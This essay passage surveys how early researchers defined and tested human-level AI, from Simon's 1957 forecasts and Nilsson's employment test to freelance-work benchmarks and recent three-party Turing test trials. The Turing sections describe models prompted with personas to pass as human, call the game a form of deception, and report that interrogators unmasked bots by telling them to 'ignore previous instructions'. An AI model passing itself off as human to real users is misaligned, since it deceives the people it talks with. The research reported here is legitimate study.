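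### The four predictions of 1957

In a 1957 talk prepared with Newell and published in *Operations Research* in 1958, Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, from ill-structured ones (Conversable Economist reprints long extracts). An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find words rather than calculate a number. Simon thought most important business decisions were closer to the ill-structured kind, and that computers were beginning to handle such problems with rules of thumb. He warned that successful examples were "still very few".

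Even so, he said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create. "In a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This definition is narrower than the 1960 one because it leaves out physical work. It also doesn't specify how well a machine must handle the problems. He gave no date for this milestone, but he predicted four others within ten years.

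| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Not by 1967, but true by 2026 at the latest |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date, because it depends on the critics |
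| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or qualitative statements about them | Not by 1967, and doubtful since |

The theorem prediction looked promising because Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had already written a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic. One of the program's proofs was shorter than Russell and Whitehead's, but the theorem was not new. One of OpenAI's models clearly met the prediction in 2026 when it produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, although people had posed the problem.

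The prediction about music is harder to judge because Simon didn't say how many critics would have to agree, or how much value counted as "considerable". In 1957 the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting.

In October 1964, Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon still stood by all four predictions with three years left, although no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. Arthur Samuel, who regularly lost to his own checkers program, was more cautious. He thought people would have to understand intelligence much better before they could instruct a machine in it.

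Thirty years later, in an interview with *Omni* magazine that Langlois cites, Simon maintained that everything had come true except the chess prediction, which was off by only a factor of four. No computer had yet beaten the champion, so this was partly a new forecast. It proved accurate, since four times ten years from 1957 is 1997, when a computer did beat the champion. His defense is much less convincing on psychology. In 1972, five years after the deadline, Newell was still complaining that psychologists asked either-or questions instead of building complete working models.

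### Why machines could not do any work by 1985

By the mid-1980s, programs could do valuable parts of particular jobs. R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But R1 could not do other work, such as answering the telephone or sweeping the floor, and nobody had built separate machines to do all the rest.

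Part of the explanation is that early methods worked on small problems and then failed on larger ones. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who found the MIT laboratory growing very fast in 1974. When Hillis returned as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". A 1982 article in *Fortune* used "first-step fallacy" for the belief that a small working program must be on the way to real machine intelligence. Attempts to extend such programs often ran into the explosive growth in possibilities that Minsky had described in 1961.

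Claude Shannon had identified another difficulty in 1961. A computer can in principle imitate any machine, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly, and nobody could describe the brain that precisely. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple, describable function. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, but Simon's programs worked differently.

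The early researchers also misjudged how much computing power they needed. In the same 1961 discussion, Minsky said it was still possible that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. Faster hardware alone was not enough. In its description of *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems*, looking back from 1985, the publisher doubts that even Simon had expected hardware to improve so quickly, but sees little reason to be satisfied with what people had done with it.

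Simon's standard also required physical skill. Langlois wrote in 2002 that machines were still far from duplicating human perception and movement, so the forecast would have failed even if the programs for office work had succeeded. Slow adoption does not excuse the failure, because Simon predicted only what machines would be able to do.

### Should old failures count against new forecasts?

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, a range that includes Simon's twenty years. These results are a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on someone's expertise.

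Simon's forecast is only limited evidence that researchers have always promised AI in twenty years. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection found only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser thinks that many researchers had learned from the early failures, and that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

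Many people had doubted the optimists from the start. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for rapid progress in 1961 and answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, his views would probably have been closer to Pierce's and Shannon's than to Simon's. That is hard to know, and *AI prediction case study 1* warns that hindsight makes past mistakes look more obvious than they were.

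RealClearHistory points out that many of the skeptics' philosophical arguments against AI from the 1960s and 1970s also collapsed as the technology advanced, and suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about timing. That is generous, because the date was the most definite part of his forecast. Conversable Economist argues that the optimism of 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded, but that the people most excited by a field's advances may tend to understate its difficulties.

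The failures count most against forecasts that, like Simon's, extrapolate from a few successes on small problems to all the work people do, and less against forecasts based on measured progress across many kinds of real work. In either case, a simple correction for optimism would be hard to justify. Multiplying Simon's twenty years by four, the factor by which he missed on chess, moves the deadline he set in 1960 to 2040, but one chess match is a poor guide to how long everything else will take.

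## Nilsson: the employment test

Simon predicted machines that could do any work a man can do, but he proposed no test for this. Nils Nilsson proposed one in 2005, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines must do the jobs people are paid to do.

### Earlier work on jobs and tools

In his 1983 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Nilsson proposed a project to build a "computer individual" that would persist over time. Such an individual might hold a job in the ordinary sense, which a program that solves one problem and then stops can't do.

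A year later, Nilsson argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people ought to welcome this, since most would probably rather do something other than their present jobs. It seemed paradoxical to him that many feared it instead, and he offered one economic and one psychological reason for the fear. He treated the loss of jobs in that paper as a consequence of AI, and twenty-one years later he used it to measure AI.

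In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had drifted from its original goal of general problem-solving toward "performance programs", which are highly skilled in one limited area. He believed that researchers were about to return to general programs, which would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. He called such systems "habile". A habile system could prepare a tax return without having the tax code built in. It would find out that tax software exists, learn to use it, and ideally notice when the software didn't suit the case.

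In 1996 Nilsson set a challenge that comes close to an employment test for a single job. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) describes the challenge, which was to build a robot that could run errands and do odd jobs in a typical office building not adapted for robots. The robot would have to do, or learn to do, any task that people there might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson didn't think its builders could anticipate every request, so the robot would have to plan and learn for itself.

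### The test and its sample of jobs

To pass Nilsson's 2005 test, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could "acceptably" perform. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, reprints the passage with a sample of 22 jobs he took from America's Job Bank, an employment website. The full list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's 2008 slides. The 22 jobs fall roughly into three groups.

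| What the job mainly requires | Jobs in Nilsson's sample |
|---|---|
| Work a person could mostly do with a computer and a telephone | Meeting and convention planner; financial examiner; computer programmer; procurement and sales engineer; paralegal; proofreader; geographer; marriage and family counselor |
| Dealing with visitors or customers on the spot | Receptionist; library assistant; lodging manager; tour guide and escort; retail salesperson |
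| Physical work or physical presence | Maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; farm, greenhouse and nursery worker; dishwasher; home health aide; small engine repairer; engine and other machine assembler; security guard; hand packer and packager |

Most of these jobs don't appear in earlier discussions of machine intelligence. Minsky's 1968 formula covered things that would require intelligence if men did them, and few people would have included packing boxes. Nilsson counted any work that people are paid to do, whether or not it was thought to require intelligence.

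The employment test has two advantages over the imitation game. First, it can measure partial progress, because Nilsson's fraction can rise one job at a time. Hayes and Ford complained in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that the imitation game could detect only complete success. Second, Nilsson's machines don't have to seem human. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) draws this contrast with Turing, noting that Nilsson cared whether a system could do useful things, not whether it could fool anyone.

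### How the fraction depends on the weighting

Nilsson didn't say whether occupations should count equally or in proportion to the number of people in them. The choice can change which of two machines scores higher.

Suppose that five of the 22 jobs (housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, home health aide, security guard and retail salesperson) employ a million people each and the other 17 employ 100,000 each, for a total of 6.7 million workers. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that an office program can acceptably do only the eight jobs in the first row of the table, while a robot can do only the jobs of housekeeping cleaner, home health aide and security guard.

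| Machine | Jobs it can do | Score counting jobs equally | Score weighting by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office program | 8 of 22 | 36% | 12% |
| Robot | 3 of 22 | 14% | 45% |

The office program is well ahead by one measure and far behind by the other. If it then learned to do a receptionist's job, its score would rise by 5 points if jobs count equally and by 15 points if they are weighted by number of workers.

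Nilsson proposed the fraction just before giving a list of job classifications, so he probably meant to count them equally. But an equal count depends on how the list divides up the work. If "computer programmer" had been split into ten specialties, one for each programming language, the office program's score would jump from 36 to 55 per cent without any change in the program. Weighting by workers avoids this, but it makes the score depend on the labor market. The office program's score would fall whenever families hired more home health aides.

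Nilsson also used a third unit, the task. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his article's abstract, which refers to automating "most of the *tasks* that humans perform for pay" (emphasis added). A machine that could do only nine tenths of the tasks in every job would score 90 per cent by tasks and zero by jobs.

The pass mark is also vague. Nilsson wrote in one place that a machine with human-level intelligence should do "many" of the things people do, in another that it must do "the jobs" people ordinarily do, and in his abstract that "most" paid tasks could be automated. These differences matter a good deal for announcing that human-level AI has arrived, but hardly at all for tracking progress.

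### Is it too hard?

Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of them.

This is a fair reply to a researcher who uses "human-level" to mean something easier. But it relies on an ambiguity in the word "humans", which can mean humanity as a whole or any individual. No individual does more than a few of those jobs, so a machine would have to match the entire workforce to pass.

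Muehlhauser took up this difficulty in *What is AGI?*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He suggested making the test more definite by drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. For truck driving, a machine would take the written and driving tests for an American commercial license. He admitted that this was a bit "unfair", since he doubted that any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. A machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably complete all that training.

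The answer works, but it changes the standard by comparing the machine with what a talented person *could learn* to do. The machine's ability to learn therefore matters more than the skills it has on the day of the exam. The standard is also well above average, because it refers to unusually skilled people.

Another weakness of vocational exams is that examiners design them for people and leave out abilities that everyone is expected to have. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that human tests assume test takers share basic features of human intelligence, so giving them to AI systems can produce misleading results. A paralegal exam, for example, doesn't need to check whether a person remembers on Thursday what a lawyer asked for on Monday, but an examiner would have to check this with a machine. A trial month in the job would be slower and more expensive than an exam,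 but it would catch problems like this.

### What "acceptably" could mean

Nilsson left "acceptably" undefined. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers one way to define it. The paper breaks each task into subtasks and asks whether AI could produce work on each one that a supervisor, client or regulator would find satisfactory, though not necessarily perfect. The answer is yes if a person only has to check the result briefly, as a supervisor might check anyone's work, and no if a person must substantially revise it. The task's score is the share of its working time taken up by the subtasks that received a yes.

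This is a sensible standard for office work, and it covers the common case where a machine writes a decent draft that somebody then has to fix. However, the same instructions state that AI cannot complete any physical subtask that requires bodily presence or manual dexterity. Anyone who applied that rule to Nilsson's sample would have concluded that machines fail at the roofer's helper and dishwasher jobs without testing one.

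No single standard for error can cover all 22 jobs. A proofreader who misses one mistake in a hundred is probably good, but a security guard who lets in one intruder in a hundred may lose the job. Employers know roughly how much error they will tolerate in each job, and the simplest reading of "acceptably" is that they decide what is acceptable.

### Jobs that change or disappear

According to the passages that MIRI quotes, Nilsson suggested testing whether "we have the capability to automate" jobs, regardless of whether anyone has automated them. Many of today's jobs will probably vanish, as buggy-whip making did, and he did not want the test to depend on what became of them. A machine that could do a hotel receptionist's job would count even if the hotel kept its human receptionist because guests liked her or because the machine cost too much.

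Employment statistics therefore prove little here, as with Simon's forecast. People can also lose their jobs without machines taking over the work, for instance when customers stop buying carriages.

Nilsson's refinement is less helpful when a machine changes the work itself. The OECD volume points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Nilsson's sample includes "dishwasher", for example. A machine now does the washing, and the person who has the job scrapes plates, loads racks and puts things away. Whether machines have automated the whole job or only part of it depends on whether an examiner uses a description from 1900 or 2005. To make scores comparable from year to year, the examiner would have to fix the list and the job descriptions at some date, and they would gradually become outdated.

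*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Nilsson counted conspicuous, paid jobs and ignored the unpaid digital labor that people contribute without anyone noticing. His list also leaves out unpaid work at home, so it includes a home health aide's care for an old man but not the same care from his daughter. This may not matter much for measuring ability, because a machine that could replace the aide could presumably help the daughter too. The omission matters more for abilities that people seldom sell, such as being a good friend.

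### One educable system

In his paper's abstract, Nilsson argued for passing the test with "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than with a separate program for each job. He advised starting with a system that had as few built-in abilities as possible, though he expected even this minimum to be extensive. It would have to include the ability to improve by learning.

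This was advice about how to reach human-level AI. The test itself, like Simon's standard, would let a collection of specialized machines score 100 per cent. Nilsson's main claim was that achieving human-level AI would necessarily *imply* that most paid tasks could be automated. If so, a failure to achieve widespread automation would show that we don't have human-level AI yet, but the claim doesn't say that automation by any means would be enough. In Turing's game, by contrast, passing was meant to be a good sign and failing proved little. *Generative AI vs. AGI* goes further than Nilsson's abstract and says that we should credit *an* AI with general human-level intelligence once it makes people obsolete in most practical things. This is more plausible than counting automation by any means as enough, because it refers to a single system.

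Nilsson preferred an educable system partly for reasons of feasibility. In his 2010 book he endorsed Turing's proposal to build a child machine and educate it, along with Minsky's 1961 advice that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable with methods from the one before. He also cited Rodney Brooks's list of what such a child would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Nilsson thought achieving these would be very hard.

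Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's statement as a practical goal for their field because they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure in fine detail. They used Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, as a contrasting example. Engineers would have to reprogram much of Watson to use it in insurance or a call center.

Educability also suggests a better answer to the problem of vanishing jobs. Examiners could wait until the machine was finished, choose some jobs that didn't exist when its builders started, and give it the same training as a new employee. Separate programs prepared for each of the 1,500 jobs on the old list would then be of little help.

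### Hayes and Ford: why build another human?

In 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued against making human-level AI a goal because human cognition, "even high-quality human cognition, is not in short supply." They wanted researchers to build machines that would amplify people's mental abilities, as hydraulic power amplifies their muscles. They looked forward to owning several of the specialized programs that critics had dismissed as idiot savants, to mow the lawn and prepare their taxes.

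Hayes and Ford also compared AI to flight. For centuries inventors had tried to build artificial birds, with flapping wings and sometimes a beak, and progress came after they stopped. Hayes and Ford thought a machine just like a person would be nearly useless.

Nilsson replied that someone will always be tempted to build machines that cost less than people, however many people there are. He added that scientists who want to understand the brain will go on making computational models of what it does. He concluded that some version of human-level AI would remain the field's long-term goal.

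In both replies, Nilsson predicts that human-level AI will remain the goal, and he was surely right, but he doesn't show that it *should*. His economic reason is a better answer than it first appears to the claim that high-quality cognition is plentiful. If it were, nobody would have to pay a surgeon or a tax lawyer so much. The comparison with birds works well against the imitation game, where the machine has to hide whatever is inhuman about it. It hardly applies to the employment test, because an airplane would pass an employment test for birds if the job were carrying mail.

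Hayes and Ford's point about amplifying people exposes a gap in Nilsson's measure. A program that lets one paralegal do the work of two changes the office as much as a machine that replaces one of two paralegals, but it scores nothing because it can't do a paralegal's job by itself.

### Paid work in 2026

Two benchmarks now apply something like Nilsson's idea to work that people deliver by computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the first. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and represents more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost about $600. The fields include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications.

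An AI agent attempts each project from beginning to end, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
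| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The last four figures come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the highest to July 2026. With 240 projects, a score of 16.1 per cent has a 95 per cent range of roughly 11 to 21, so chance can't explain the rise from 2.5. Better models account for only part of the rise, since Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer ones also ran with stronger supporting software. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the best score may well be higher by now.

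The index's standard is arguably stricter than Nilsson's. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, describes the standard as the quality a paying client would accept, but the evaluators judge whether the work matches a professional's, and a client with a deadline might accept something slightly worse. A second human professional would also lose some of these comparisons, so human-level performance does not require a perfect score.

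OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons. A month later, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 per cent.

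Both scores measure the share of work that is as good as a professional's, so the difference between them must come mostly from the kinds of task. A typical GDPval task is to produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides from supplied background files, which is close to what language models already do. Many Remote Labor Index projects require a three-dimensional model, a building design or an animation. These take longer, and a single visible flaw can spoil them. Either score alone would give a very wrong idea of how much paid work machines could do in the autumn of 2025.

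Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, because somebody has already talked to the client, worked out what was wanted and collected the files. Even high scores would therefore not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

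The benchmarks also cover very little of Nilsson's sample. The Remote Labor Index bears directly on the computer programmer and perhaps, through data analysis, on the geographer. GDPval covers more office work, but neither benchmark can test whether a machine can wash dishes, repair a small engine or help on a roof. Fourteen of the 22 jobs mostly happen in a particular place. Even in the other eight, much of the work doesn't produce a file that someone can hand in. A marriage counselor sees the same couple for months, and a convention planner has to cope if the hotel floods the night before. Nilsson's office robot had to last a year and handle requests that its builders had never thought of, and neither benchmark includes such a trial.

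## Whether passing for human in conversation is enough

The early definitions differ first on whether typed answers are enough to show human-level intelligence. Turing's interrogator sees nothing else, while Nilsson would judge a machine by whether it can plan a convention or clean a house.

### The case for conversation

An interrogator can ask about any subject, whether chess, a sonnet, a family quarrel or a blocked sink, and can press on any answer that sounds rehearsed. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) quotes Turing's view that the method suits "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". A machine that had prepared only a few subjects would answer badly as soon as the interrogator moved to another. If it keeps answering well whatever the subject, general intelligence is the most natural explanation.

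Long before computers, René Descartes assumed that machines could not think, and held that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his assumption.

This argument is about what an interrogator *can* ask. It does little for a machine that passes because nobody asked it anything hard.

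### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), began by repairing the test. Human judges can be gullible, and they can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. He therefore replaced the judge's verdict with a capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence:

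1. In an hour, a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. A very large and clever team lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
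4. The interrogator answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

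The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replies in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no machine could pass a Turing test by memorizing conversations. If the interrogator typed only 20 sentences, choosing each from 10,000 possibilities, the machine would need to store at least 10⁸⁰ conversations, about the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block could answer that he was attacking a definition, and that a machine that is possible in principle is enough to refute one. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes even that in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if Block is right about the definition, Copeland's reply to Shannon and McCarthy's dictionary machine also applies here, and conversation can still be good evidence of intelligence.

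Language models compose replies to sentences that nobody has typed before, so they do not work like Block's machine. They do memorize some things, as their mistakes on altered riddles suggest. An interrogator who worries about memorization can alter the question.

### French's seagulls

Block thought an unintelligent machine could pass Turing's test. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, thought that any machine that passed would have to be intelligent, but that only something that had lived a human life could pass. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers agree to certify a flying machine only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail. The test detects only flight like a seagull's, and French thought Turing's test similarly detects only human intelligence.

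French also explained how an interrogator could identify the machine. The day before the game, she asks a group of people to rate odd suggestions from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. "Flugblogs" sounds awful because it calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", while "Flugly" suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". She then asks both players the same questions, and the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average is almost certainly the human. French called such questions subcognitive because the answers depend on unconscious associations that people acquire over a lifetime. He thought there were far too many of these associations for anyone to program in.

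Peter Turney replied to French in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a machine could get the associations from text. His program measured how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages, and it gave human-like answers to French's examples. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed on other simple questions of this kind. French had meanwhile repeated in *Peeking behind the screen* that the test was too hard for any machine that was not a "carbon copy" of a person physically, socially and in behavior. Language models have since learned from much more text than Turney used, and the recent trials bear on whether he or French was right.

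### Hayes and Ford's con artist

Hayes and Ford asked why anyone would want to build another human, and they also criticized Turing's game as an experiment. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds when it finds no difference. A machine passes Turing's game when the judge finds no difference between it and a human, but a cleverer judge might have found one.

Hayes and Ford also objected that the machine would have to think about hiding any inhuman talents, monitoring the impression it makes and persuading the judge that its human rival is the machine. The result, they wrote, would be "an artificial con artist". One prize-winning program sometimes mistyped a word and then backspaced to correct it at human speed. Hayes and Ford thought researchers who took such a goal seriously would neglect useful work and disown successes, such as the AI techniques in cameras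 and copiers, because nothing about them seemed human.

Researchers can fix the experimental problem by including a program that is known to be weak. If judges regularly catch it, this suggests they are paying attention, so their failure to catch a stronger program is evidence that it can pass for human. The complaint about deception is harder to answer, because the game's rules require deception. Hayes and Ford were right that the game was a poor research goal, but the programs that eventually did well at it were general-purpose language models, which needed only a page of instructions to play.

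### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. According to Block, it ranked "father" above "everybody", so if you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. It could also turn "you" into "I" and return to an earlier remark containing "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But people who set out to test the program were seldom fooled for long.

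The Loebner Prize was an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that it offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges in a three-player game, and $100,000 for passing a version that required a robot body. Nobody won either prize, though the organizers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs, according to Hayes and Ford.

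In 2014, the organizers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They relied on Turing's 70 per cent figure. Temtsin and colleagues object that this figure was a forecast, not a pass mark. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and ignorance.

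Trials became much larger with language models. In the online game *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games with a bot. Each game had only one partner, so players could not compare a bot with a human side by side.

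### Jones and Bergen's three-party trials

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen brought back the human competitor. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

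One prompt told the model little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The other added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Program | Prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
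| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was the weak program needed to address Hayes and Ford's objection. Both groups identified it as a machine far more often than chance, so they could tell at least some machines from people.

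The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions or humor in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which counts against French, who expected them to expose a machine that had not lived a human life. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

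### Longer games and other judges

In a further study, Jones and Bergen had 205 people from Prolific talk for 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games with the persona prompt. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and a spoken form that differs markedly from the written one. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona, and the games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two thirds. In 23 assessments, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right only twice. In an earlier test among rock climbers, however,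 a model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear, the kind of failure French predicted.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. Their interrogators, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, had no time limit and identified it in 36 of 37 games. The model and its instructions are a likelier explanation for the successes elsewhere than short time limits, which Temtsin and colleagues suspect. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games lasted slightly longer than the New Zealand games did on average, and game length had no significant effect on accuracy in the New Zealand trial. The New Zealand researchers also told their model to use "formal language", while the successful persona used slang.

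Nobody in these trials was an expert interrogator. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did no better, but they say that specialists in AI or psychology might do better. In Rathi, Bergen and Jones's *Judging the Judges*, 50 people each read 50 transcripts of two-party tests. They were right 60 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the original interrogators. They showed no sign of improving with practice, but they received no feedback, which makes it hard to learn. The two-hour interviews that Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor specified in a 2002 bet would be a harder test than any of these.

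### Did Turing's forecast come true?

Turing's forecast amounts to a win rate of at least 30 per cent. GPT-4.5 with a persona won more than twice that, so the forecast came true, about 25 years late. Fulfilling it also took far more storage than he expected. LLaMa-3.1-405B's 405 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times the 10⁹ digits in his forecast.

Turing's threshold was low. In the five-minute trial with interrogators from Prolific, ELIZA won 20 of 73 games, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 17 to 38 per cent. The result therefore doesn't rule out that ELIZA, a program from 1966, met the threshold with these interrogators. In the 15-minute games, it clearly fell short.

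Interrogators judged LLaMa to be the human close to 50 per cent of the time overall, the rate expected of a perfect imitation, although it did better with Prolific participants than with students. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent means that, strictly speaking, it could be distinguished from a person, since anyone who knew of the result could beat chance by reversing the interrogators' verdicts. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can win by seeming more human than most of them. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

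Turing originally compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. Temtsin and colleagues also ran that game, and the men fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 and LLaMa scored almost the same as the men. The players and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-prompted model could meet Turing's original standard too.

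### Was the test weak?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent without teaching it any mathematics or science, so the score doesn't mainly measure general intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win by tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than the real person beside it. That is a good argument that the models were fluent and socially skilled, but hardly anyone checked whether they could do everything else an intelligent person can do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Segersven and Henttonen similarly treat it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community.

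Some of the test's weakness comes from how researchers have run it. Five minutes of small talk with a stranger is much easier than the oral examination Turing compared the game to. Several hours of questioning by a panel of specialists would be closer to the kind of test needed to support the claim that passing in conversation is enough.

### Have machines reached human level?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, went further and answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. An extract published by Briefly starts with GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, then cites gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments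 later confirmed. The argument would be much weaker if it depended on the Turing test, but the other evidence means that it doesn't.

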